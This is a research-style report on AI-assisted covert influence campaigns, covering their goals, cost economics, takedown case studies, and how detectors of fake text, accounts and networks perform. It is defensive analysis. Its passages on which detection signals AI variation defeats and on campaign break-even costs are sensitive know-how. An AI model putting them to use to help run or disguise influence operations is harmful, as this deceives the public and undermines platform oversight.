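# Defending online discourse by denying AI influence campaigns their objectives

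## What influence campaigns seek and two ways to stop them

An influence operation, also called an influence campaign, is an organised effort to sway public debate that hides who is behind it. Governments run such operations against foreign publics and their own citizens. Political parties, contractors working for paying clients, and people who only want advertising money run them too. The message may be true or false, since the deception concerns the source. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the term by covertness or deception, regardless of whether the message is true. It reports that Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Twitter (now X) removed well over a hundred influence operations from dozens of countries between 2016 and the start of 2023. That count includes only operations that were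 found and made public.

Influence campaigns now use generative AI to produce their content. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), a study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, describes more than 300 accounts and other assets on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites that push video and audio commentary on world affairs from AI personas. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) covers leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which seems to use generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. She leaves open whether such campaigns move public opinion.

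Platforms can look for the operators of influence campaigns and remove them, or they can change their own rules so that manipulation gains little no matter who attempts it. Following one campaign from beginning to end helps show where each response takes effect.

### One campaign, step by step

Spamouflage is a long-running pro-Chinese operation. The investigator Ben Nimmo traced two of its videos in an essay for a Carnegie Endowment collection (2022).

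For the first video, from November 2020, the operators started with a YouTube account, a Facebook page with no followers, and a cluster of Twitter accounts, probably automated, that all used cartoon cats as profile pictures. Operators can create accounts like these, buy them or steal them. Elsewhere in the Carnegie Endowment collection, Jacob Wallis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes 940 accounts that Twitter linked to the Chinese government in 2019. Many had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment before they switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. His team hypothesized that a proxy for the government had bought them second-hand. The accounts posted during Beijing working hours, whatever locations their profiles listed.

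For content, the operators next used a video about the worsening American epidemic, with an English headline missing most of its spaces. To distribute it, they posted it on all three platforms, and the cat accounts retweeted it and one another. The video failed to find an audience. Nobody outside the cluster shared it, and YouTube soon took down the account that had posted it.

The second video asked what had happened to the United States, "the world's largest superpower", in the pandemic. It went out on the same three platforms, and this time the Venezuelan foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

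The last step, effect, is hard to trace. A follower count does not show how many people watched a video, and those who did may not have been influenced by it. Comparing the two videos is still useful. In both cases the operators controlled the accounts, the content and the first round of distribution, and those steps looked much alike. The difference between the video that failed and the one that succeeded was a real person with a genuine following, whom the operators did not control.

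### How far a campaign travels: the Breakout Scale

In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Nimmo proposed a way to grade this difference while an operation is still running. The scale uses two observable measures, the number of platforms that carry the material and the number of communities that see it. A community here is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

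A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. A ring of bots that retweet each other is one example, and a partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers may be another, if all its followers already agree. A Category Two operation either appears on many platforms without leaving its original community or reaches several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion fits the first description because it posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums but typically drew no response from real users. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American personas, fits the second because in October 2019 it reached supporters of Black Lives Matter, gun rights and LGBTQ rights, but only on Instagram. In Category Three, several communities on each of several platforms share the material. Spamouflage reached this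 category in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its material.

An operation reaches Category Four when it spreads beyond social media and mainstream outlets report its claims uncritically, even if they don't endorse them. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* illustrated an article about a backlash against Starbucks with two tweets, both from Internet Research Agency accounts. In Category Five, a celebrity or politician amplifies the material. Nimmo ranks this above press coverage because a candidate's words prompt coverage from many outlets at once, and because a pop star reaches people who never read the news. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, moved Secondary Infektion straight from Category Two to Category Five by presenting its leaked trade documents shortly before the 2019 election. An operation enters Category Six when it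 triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. Indian Chronicles, a fake-news network, reached Category Six when it staged an event in Switzerland and Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over it.

A long campaign is graded at each point in time, so Spamouflage is best described as usually Category Two, with occasional jumps to Category Five. Researchers can also use the grades to decide how to disclose an operation. Publicising a Category Three operation may give it the press coverage that makes it Category Four, so Nimmo suggests that researchers tell the platforms first in such cases.

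The scale grades only potential impact. An operation must be seen to succeed, but reaching many people does not guarantee success. The scale also fails to capture campaigns that do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, makes this criticism and cites an operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which a commercial service ran fake personas for clients. Anthropic also concluded that campaigns built on relationships and on fitting into a community need a different measure.

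### What the operators want

Changing opinions is the aim most people think of first, but it has the most doubtful record of success. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. We can't tell from that figure how much of the belief came from the Soviet campaign and how much from distrust with other roots. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation around the 2016 US election had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. It is easier to show that operators can get people who already hold a view to act on it. In 2016 the same Russian organisation used Facebook to call both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre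 in Houston, and real people turned up for each.

Other operators try to fake popularity. When many seemingly independent accounts post around one hashtag, it looks as if "everyone" holds the same view, and people take cues from what their peers seem to believe. Schroeder and colleagues expect coordinated groups of AI agents to be good at this, because each agent can keep its own identity and vary its wording. Fake popularity also helps operators reach other goals, since ranking systems tend to show people what already looks popular.

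Harassment, by contrast, can succeed by silencing a single person, no matter how many others see it. In 2021, Twitter removed a campaign supporting the Tanzanian government that had filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts.

Some campaigns aim to make money. Around the 2016 US election, entrepreneurs in Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, ran Facebook groups and websites on American politics as a business. During Australia's 2019 election, operators in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia built large Facebook pages on nationalist and often Islamophobic themes, then used them to post links to sites that earned advertising revenue. Some groups also run campaigns for paying clients. Wallis cites a 2020 Oxford Internet Institute estimate that $60 million had been spent on disinformation for hire since 2009.

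An operator may also want people to distrust everything, including honest sources. Low-quality material can achieve this, even if the campaign is caught, because news of a large fake campaign makes people suspicious of genuine accounts too. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may even welcome exposure, which is a problem for any defence that relies on finding and announcing campaigns. An operator can also distract people by flooding a topic so that an unwelcome story gets less attention, which doesn't require anyone to believe the material.

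Some operators also want to impress their sponsors. Because the effect of an operation is so hard to measure, intelligence agencies have been able to exaggerate the impact of theirs for bureaucratic gain, as Goldstein and colleagues note, citing Thomas Rid's history of disinformation. A contractor paid by the post presumably has the same incentive. Such an operator wants impressive totals to report, and bought likes raise those totals as well as real ones do.

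A campaign can pursue several of these aims at once, and a defence that hinders one may not affect another. For example, limiting reach hurts an operator who needs viewers but does little for an activist facing a stream of false complaints.

### Detection and denial

A detection-based defence finds a campaign's accounts, content or operators and removes or labels them. This usually results in a takedown, in which a platform or an AI company removes a whole network, often with a public report. A denial defence is a rule that applies to every author and reduces what manipulators can gain, without anyone needing to identify them. Examples include limiting how widely users can forward a message and giving little weight to volume when ranking content. Making accounts more expensive for everyone is also a denial defence, because the expense reduces a manipulator's net gain.

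The term "deterrence by denial" comes from military strategy. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, distinguished two ways of persuading an enemy not to attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, and the standard example is nuclear retaliation. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack will not achieve its purpose, for example because the defender's conventional forces can stop an invasion at the border. Unlike denial, punishment requires knowing who the attacker is, which is difficult when attackers rely on hiding their identity.

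The analogy with deterrence is limited because deterrence depends on the attacker expecting to fail. An influence operator whose staff report inflated numbers may never realize that a campaign is failing. Denial can still make such a campaign ineffective, even if the operator doesn't give it up.

In the mid-2010s, for example, political operatives used networks of bots to push topics into Twitter's trending list, and Twitter reweighted its trending algorithm to reduce the bots' effect. Goldstein and colleagues report that later takedowns suggest some well-resourced state propagandists then moved from flooding hashtags to running fewer, better-developed personas. Nobody ran a controlled test of whether Twitter's change caused this shift, and operators had other reasons to make it, since identical text across many accounts was also easy to detect. Some kept their bots and used them for replies,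 likes and retweets. The change to the algorithm probably closed off one easy tactic, and the operators adapted.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* grew out of an October 2021 workshop held by OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It sorts possible countermeasures by four things a propagandist needs: a capable language model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that believes it. Most defences that deny campaigns their objectives act on distribution, where the report lists proof that an account belongs to a real person and standards for checking where content came from. The report does not endorse any single measure and says none would solve the problem alone. It also warns that language models would make influence campaigns harder to detect, since investigators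 often found campaigns through copied text and a model can word every post differently.

### What a post has to earn

The same report includes a calculation of when AI saves a propagandist money. If a person reviews each machine-written post before it goes out, AI is cheaper than human writing when the reviewer can find a usable draft in less time than it takes to write a post from scratch. If one draft in five is usable, the reviewer has to read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

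*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) developed this into a fuller cost model. Musser used press reports on wages and quotas at Russian troll operations to estimate that a hand-written post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with a mean of $0.44. Running a language model cost about $0.01 per post. With a human reviewing the drafts, AI saved money on average once a quarter of them were usable, and a highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70%. Musser noted that content is only part of the total cost, since maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

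A simple illustration puts the two costs together. Let an account cost *c* and publish *m* posts before the platform removes it. Let each post cost *k* to write, and let each real viewer be worth *v* to the operator. Over its life the account costs *c* + *mk*. If each post reaches *r* real viewers, the account brings in *mrv*. Setting the two equal and solving for *r* gives the break-even reach, the number of real viewers per post at which the campaign covers its cost:

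break-even reach = (*k* + *c*/*m*) / *v*

The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. They set the value of a viewer at one cent throughout.

| Situation | Writing a post (*k*) | An account (*c*) | Posts before removal (*m*) | Break-even reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | $1.00 | $0.30 | 50 | about 101 |
| AI writes the posts | $0.01 | $0.30 | 50 | 1.6 |
| AI, dearer accounts | $0.01 | $5.00 | 50 | 11 |
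| AI, faster removal | $0.01 | $0.30 | 2 | 16 |
| AI, dearer accounts and faster removal | $0.01 | $5.00 | 2 | 251 |

A dollar per post is at the high end for a troll farm. At Musser's mean of $0.44, a post breaks even at about 45 viewers. He estimates that using AI drafts with a human reviewer saves roughly two-thirds, which lowers the break-even point to about 15 viewers. Full automation lowers it below two, so almost any audience would cover the cost of a post.

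AI also makes the cost of accounts matter more. When human writers charge a dollar a post, the account adds less than a cent. Once writing costs a cent, the account makes up more than a third of the total, and further savings on text can achieve very little.

The last three rows show that account costs and detection reinforce each other. The formula contains the ratio *c*/*m*, so the effects of higher account prices and shorter account lifespans multiply. More expensive accounts alone raise the break-even point by about 9 viewers, and faster removal alone raises it by about 14, but together they raise it by about 249. Removing an account does little to a campaign that can replace it for thirty cents, and a five-dollar account is a minor expense if it lasts for months.

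Detection by platforms affects *m*, rules that make accounts harder to get affect *c*, and detection by AI companies affects *k*. Musser's results on detection by AI companies are discouraging. If the only model available to a propagandist were monitored, catching one output in ten would remove any reason to use it. But if an open model can be downloaded and works 90% as well, and both models give usable text more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, or under two and a half cents a post.

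Cutting off advertising money, or refusing to count bought engagement, lowers *v*. Limits on spread, and ranking that discounts unknown sources or rewards agreement between opponents, reduce the reach a post actually gets without changing the reach it needs to break even. Friction, meaning a small delay or prompt before someone posts or shares, slightly raises the break-even figure by taking up the author's time, though this hardly affects a script. It also reduces the number of people who pass the post on. A reach limit has to be nearly total to defeat a campaign that breaks even at 1.6 viewers per post, but a moderate limit may be enough against one that needs 251.

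The value of a viewer is the least certain of these numbers. For a content farm, it is close to the advertising revenue per visit, which can be measured. For a state trying to swing an election, nobody knows it, and a government can run a campaign at a loss for years. In a harassment campaign, the target may be worth more than all the other viewers combined. For a contractor whose client looks only at total views, a fake view is worth as much as a real one. In these last two cases, break-even reach barely constrains the operator.

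## What takedown reports show about reach

A machine-written post may need fewer than two real viewers to cover its cost. Most of what outsiders know about how many people a campaign reached comes from takedown reports, which platforms and AI companies publish after removing a network. Platforms have also let independent researchers examine the data in a few cases.

### Six networks before the 2022 US midterms

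In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six covert networks that it had removed shortly before the US midterm elections. Twitter had found technical links to China for three networks and to Iran for the other three. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, reported that the 1,955 accounts had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had no likes.

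The 84% figure somewhat overstates the failure because the totals include retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original author. One account in a China-linked network retweeted more than 300 times a day while it was active. Some of the tweets with no likes were therefore retweets that could not have earned any, but the published totals don't show how many.

The networks also varied widely in engagement. One Iran-linked group of 16 accounts posted about 3% of the tweets and got 1.36 million likes, roughly 55 per tweet. Its leading persona posed as an American liberal and used the hashtags of a community of Trump opponents who follow and retweet one another. It had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements each. A China-linked group of 22 accounts posted ten times as many tweets as the Iran-linked group but averaged about two likes per tweet.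 A network of three accounts posing as Florida voters never got more than 78 likes on a tweet.

Like counts also understate the reach of what may have been the most interesting of the six. A five-account network linked to Iran ran a fake progressive advocacy group called 10Votes. The group had 2,244 Twitter followers, and its best tweet drew 612 engagements. But a candidate for county commissioner in Texas posted its endorsement on Facebook, the Senate candidate John Fetterman thanked it for its support, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. The candidates' replies were mostly routine courtesies, but their campaigns had treated a fake group as a minor ally.

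DiResta and colleagues concluded that real politicians, influencers and members of the public still dominated the conversations the networks had tried to enter.

### Four campaigns that used AI

AI companies see influence operations from a different position, because operators use their tools to plan and write. Two of the cases below come from OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) and *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025). The other two come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic labels each group it tracks "GTG" (generative threat group) followed by a number.

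| Campaign | What the operators ran | Audience the company found | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News (OpenAI) | Fake news outlets for Africa and the UK, with an AI newsreader on video | 172 followers on its main X account; about 1,900 each on YouTube and TikTok | Two, lowered from Three |
| Nine–emdash Line (OpenAI) | Posts in English and Cantonese, mostly on X | Minimal or no engagement for most posts | Two |
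| GTG-54002 (Anthropic) | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 fake news sites, plus more than 300 X accounts | Little observable engagement | Two |
| GTG-84005 (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake Malaysian news site | No evidence of spread into real communities | Two |

Stop News originated in Russia and appeared to be the work of a marketing company. OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024 and rated it Category Three, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites, which OpenAI took as a sign of success. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently added their content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two.

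People may have watched the operation's videos despite its lower rating. One of its YouTube channels listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, an average of 5,100 each. If a tenth of those views came from real people, and each person was worth the one cent assumed in the break-even table, a video was worth about $5, which may well cover the cost of an AI-written script. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the press had cited them. The Breakout Scale grades that kind of spread, so it doesn't account for several hundred people watching a video and doing nothing about it.

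The operation Nine–emdash Line originated in China. OpenAI named it after China's "nine-dash line" claim in the South China Sea and the em dashes in the operation's AI-written posts. The operators posted attacks on Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos and Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists. Often the only replies came from their own accounts, and in one case an operator wrote both an attack on the activists and a reply defending them. After OpenAI banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts, part of the network kept posting on X, where the Philippine news site Philstar.com found it independently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes another cluster that shared similar material about Marcos, and rates that cluster Category One.

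Anthropic traced GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Its operators used Claude to invent stories and rewrite real journalism, sometimes giving the same article opposite political slants for different audiences. They wrote for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and Anthropic concluded that their political positions depended on who was paying them. Their sites revealed the coordination in September 2025 by publishing almost identical articles on Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

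GTG-84005 was a commercial platform for profiling voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies and running fake accounts. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. Users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and someone asked for a million on one politician's account. The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them.

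### What AI changed, and what it didn't

AI has become a routine tool in influence campaigns. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. Of these, 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024. The EEAS warns that its sample doesn't represent all such activity. X accounts for 88% of what it logged, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most large platforms. Some of the rise may also be due to analysts looking harder for AI. The EEAS describes much of the AI material as low-quality, with little organic engagement.

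The best evidence on volume comes from a single website, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost unchanged from sources such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant, and a few published pieces accidentally included traces of the instructions. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the switch. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's more active period before AI, and the range of topics widened.

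Copying and pasting takes almost no effort, so the site can't have gained much from easier writing. AI gave it text that a search engine could not match to an original. It also let the site use mainstream sources, because the model could add the operators' slant. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time.

They also tested whether the new articles were worse propaganda. They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets raised readers' agreement with the articles' main claims by a similar amount, and readers found the site equally credible. But the researchers had asked participants to read the articles, so the study did not measure how many people came to DC Weekly on their own.

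AI has probably also increased the number of languages that influence campaigns use. A vendor study, Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, found that pro-Russia accounts now use a median of six languages, up from two in 2024.

Staffing has changed most. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 election. One of Anthropic's 2026 cases involved a single operator in Bangladesh who generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, to be turned into videos. Maintaining a persona that talks to people takes more work than publishing a headline, so the two outputs are not equivalent, but one person can now do work that used to need an office of people. C. Shawn Eib, an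 investigator at the detection company Alethea, told Axios that the lower cost of entry lets many more firms sell influence services.

None of this has reliably brought campaigns a larger audience. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), another Graphika study, reviewed well-documented operations that use AI, including Spamouflage, and found that production had become faster and larger in scale while organic reach remained limited. It also found the content crude, with stiff synthetic presenters, broken text and bad grammar. That last finding is quickly becoming outdated, and Two Six Technologies already disputes it, pointing to better content and more human-like accounts. Yet in the cases Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, most of the content still drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest genuine reach came through state broadcasters, which already had listeners.

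As in the Spamouflage example, AI helps with the steps that operators already controlled. A better sentence doesn't give a new account any followers.

### Who saw the Russian trolls in 2016

These campaigns may have failed only because somebody removed them. The Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation is a useful comparison because it was still running on election day in 2016.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names and answered surveys between April and October 2016. The researchers collected everything that the accounts these people followed had posted in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion posts. They then picked out the posts from accounts Twitter later identified as foreign influence accounts.

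An estimated 32 million American users could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts, far more than any campaign in the table seems to have reached. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the final month the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mostly reached people who already leaned towards its preferred candidate.

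By election day, 75–80% of exposure to the Russian accounts' posts came through retweets, mainly by ordinary users, rather than from following the accounts. A rule that slowed resharing for everyone would have slowed these retweets without anyone having to recognise the Russian accounts.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They estimated a vote shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him. The study rules out large effects better than small ones. Its tests on policy positions could generally exclude shifts of more than 0.2 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a shift of about 0.01, the size of effect found in a large field experiment on targeted issue advertising. The study is observational, covers only Twitter, and counts posts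 that appeared in a feed whether or not the user read them.

### How far to trust the low numbers

Takedown reports cover only campaigns that someone caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 campaigns reach a real audience. Investigators catch 2 of those 20, because their operators are careful, and 48 of the other 80. Then only 4% of the caught campaigns reached an audience, compared with 20% of all campaigns. The bias could also run the other way, since a journalist is more likely to notice a campaign that many people see. Nobody knows the true rates. Nine–emdash Line was easy to spot because its accounts used stock photos and default handles and reused hashtags from earlier operations, all of which a more careful operator would have avoided.

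The number of campaigns exposed also depends on who is looking for them. OpenAI and Anthropic see only operators who use their models, so a campaign that runs entirely on a downloaded model may never appear in their reports. Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) had each cut the offices that exchanged information with private companies about foreign operations. A drop in the number of exposed campaigns after those cuts would be weak evidence that there were fewer campaigns.

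The companies also assess their own cases, whereas in 2022 outside researchers could count the likes themselves. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes how that arrangement collapsed under political pressure, after the Stanford Internet Observatory had published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. When X announced in 2026 that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, it did not say how much engagement they had received.

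Companies can also rate operations too high. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but it found no evidence that the content had reached a wider audience. Content from GTG-54002 also appeared in many places without spreading further, and that operation received a Category Two rating. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires several communities on each of several platforms to share the material, so the Bangladeshi case looks closer to Category Two.

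Removal may have kept reach low. DiResta and colleagues credit Twitter's staff with disrupting the 2022 networks before they gained significant reach, and Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience. The 2016 campaign gives this some support because the share of exposure from retweets grew steadily as the election approached. If a platform stopped looking for campaigns because their reach was low, that reach might rise.

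Engagement is also a poor measure of how many people watched something, and a worse measure of whether they believed it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of its videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Bought views would explain this, but so would real people who watched without reacting. Participants in the DC Weekly experiment changed their opinions after reading an article, a change that a like count would not have measured.

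Engagement counts on the operators' own posts also don't include people who retell a story. The posts of CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, received minimal engagement, yet VIGINUM judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if other people repeat the claims. One invented story that DC Weekly had helped to spread claimed that Ukraine's president had bought yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it.

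### Why sponsors keep paying

Stop News was active again within a year of its exposure. The Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor behind an operation called Doppelgänger that imitates Western news sites, has lasted longer. The EU sanctioned it in July 2023, but leaked files described in *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* include an internal project report from the agency dated June 2025. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used leaked screenshots of the agency's Facebook advertising accounts to estimate that, after the sanctions, its advertisements drew more than 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000. That is about $2.75 a click, or 275 times the one-cent value of a viewer in the break-even table. A click is worth more than a view, but a sponsor watching the return on its money would probably still have questioned the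 spending.

One explanation is that sponsors see different numbers. A client of the Malaysian platform would have seen millions of views on a dashboard, including some the client had ordered. The dashboard would not have shown that the content lacked a real audience.

Sponsors may also care more about a rare hit than about the average post. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, an essay on Russia's disinformation apparatus, quotes a leaked record from September 2023 in which Sofia Zakharova, a member of Putin's presidential staff, discusses an invented story about child abductions. "The Americans seriously published it," she said. "That's a success." A sponsor who measures success this way can tolerate thousands of posts with no likes, and AI has made those posts cheap to produce. At Musser's figure of one cent per post, generating 8,913 texts costs about $89. Full articles cost more, but even at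 fifty times that price the total would be under $4,500, excluding accounts, websites and staff.

Alarm abroad can also benefit a campaign's operators. Thomas Rid, discussing leaked Doppelgänger documents with Lawfare, described a "feedback loop" in which believing that a threat is huge helps to make it significant. Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. After X's 2026 announcement, politicians similarly exaggerated the number of accounts posting about data centres, giving it as 200,000 when it was about 200.

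These findings weaken the hope that denial will deter sponsors, because many would have stopped already if a small audience were enough to discourage them. In the foreword to the EEAS report, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, hopes that operators will reconsider whether the time and money are worth it. Yet the EEAS expects Russian activity to intensify in 2026. It notes that Russia's budget for state-controlled media will rise by 7% to 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion), though that is only an indirect sign of spending on covert networks.

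Takedown reports can't show how many sponsors gave up or never started, because those sponsors leave no network to take down. Deterrence seems most plausible for operators that depend on advertising revenue, such as content farms, because they notice when it falls. It could also work on a client that reads in a takedown report that the account it paid for had 172 followers. A state that values the attempt itself, or a contractor whose client never checks the results, has little reason to stop.

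## Detection and takedown

Sponsors who don't mind a small audience will keep commissioning campaigns, so investigators still have to find the accounts. They can start from the wording of the posts, the behaviour of each account, the links between accounts, the technical traces accounts leave on a platform's servers, or the prompts operators typed into an AI model. AI has weakened some of these signals much more than others.

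### Text classifiers

A text classifier estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. On long documents, the best classifiers now make very few mistakes. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested several classifiers on 36,427 documents from a collection averaging 751 words per document. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's general-purpose model, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. (One author works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind.) Disguising the text doesn't help much against the best commercial products. In the tests reported in *MELD* (2026), GPTZero caught 95.7% of ordinary AI text at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 92.9% when the test also included text altered to fool detectors.

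Detectors do poorly on social media posts, which are much shorter. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, built a set of 12,000 short texts about nine disasters, half written by people and half by a small language model adapted to the task. Fourteen detector set-ups scored between 0.402 and 0.517 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. When false alarms were kept rare, the best of them caught 3.6% of the AI posts. Training one detector on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, but much of that gain came from surface features such as punctuation and hashtags, which may differ in the next campaign. A post of one or two sentences gives any detector little to work with, but Zhou and Zhan did not test Pangram, so text length may not explain the whole gap between the two studies.

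People often fail to recognize AI text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 participants judged news fragments and correctly identified AI text 58.4% of the time. The AI fragments came from models no newer than GPT-4o, which is now old.

How strictly a platform interprets a detector's result also affects how often it wrongly flags human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays that students had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays AI-written, but GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold under a looser threshold that also counted essays it had labelled "mixed".

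The larger problem is that AI authorship is weak evidence of a fake account. Many genuine users write or translate their posts with AI, and a campaign can still pay people to write. Better text analysis also puts honest users at risk of being identified, including dissidents who post under pseudonyms. In a study by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone.

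### How accounts behave

Older bots were detectable because they posted too fast and around the clock. Two Six Technologies tracked pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that the accounts had halved their output and were posting more slowly. It also found that more of the pro-Russia accounts now go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. Operators also reuse old accounts for new campaigns, so a recent creation date is a less useful warning sign than it was.

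The firm's own models still do fairly well. On average, 86% of the accounts they flagged were fake, and they found 83% of the fake accounts in the test data. But the firm looked only for long-lived accounts that at least sometimes post openly pro-Russia or pro-China material. It left out throwaway accounts that push one story and accounts that comment only on another country's politics.

AI-run accounts may also be detectable by their consistency. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small models play eight political personas in 11,520 replies to Reddit threads. The personas varied so little across topics that Olejnik suggests looking for accounts that are too consistent to be human. Nobody has yet shown that this works on real accounts, and some real people are very consistent.

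### How accounts are linked

Investigators have usually learned more from examining groups of accounts than from examining accounts one by one. In *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab identified ten accounts that wrote original posts and 165 bots that amplified them over a year. Most of the bots served a single writer account, a pattern that looks very unlike an ordinary readership on a network graph.

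Measuring how well such methods work is hard because nobody knows the full list of fake accounts on a real platform. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) got round this by taking posts from up to 195 genuine Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran and adding 5 to 20 artificial channels that pushed a fictional story amid ordinary-looking posts. They then ran five standard detectors on the combined data. The scores below use the same scale as the disaster study.

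| What the detector looks for | Campaign that repeats itself | Campaign that varies |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Perfect | No information |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Not reported separately | 0.63–0.93 |
| Similar meaning, across languages | 1.00 | 1.00 if the channels post the story often; 0.87–0.94 if rarely |

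Campaign staff used to have to spend time varying the wording and timing of posts. A language model can now do this at almost no cost, and the variation is enough to make the first three detectors perform at about chance. Comparing the meaning of posts works much better, even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English.

The scores in the last row make the detector look more useful than it is. When each channel pushed a vague story only once a day, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the best-disguised campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones. With ten campaign channels and 195 genuine ones, that is roughly 32 false alarms for eight correct detections.

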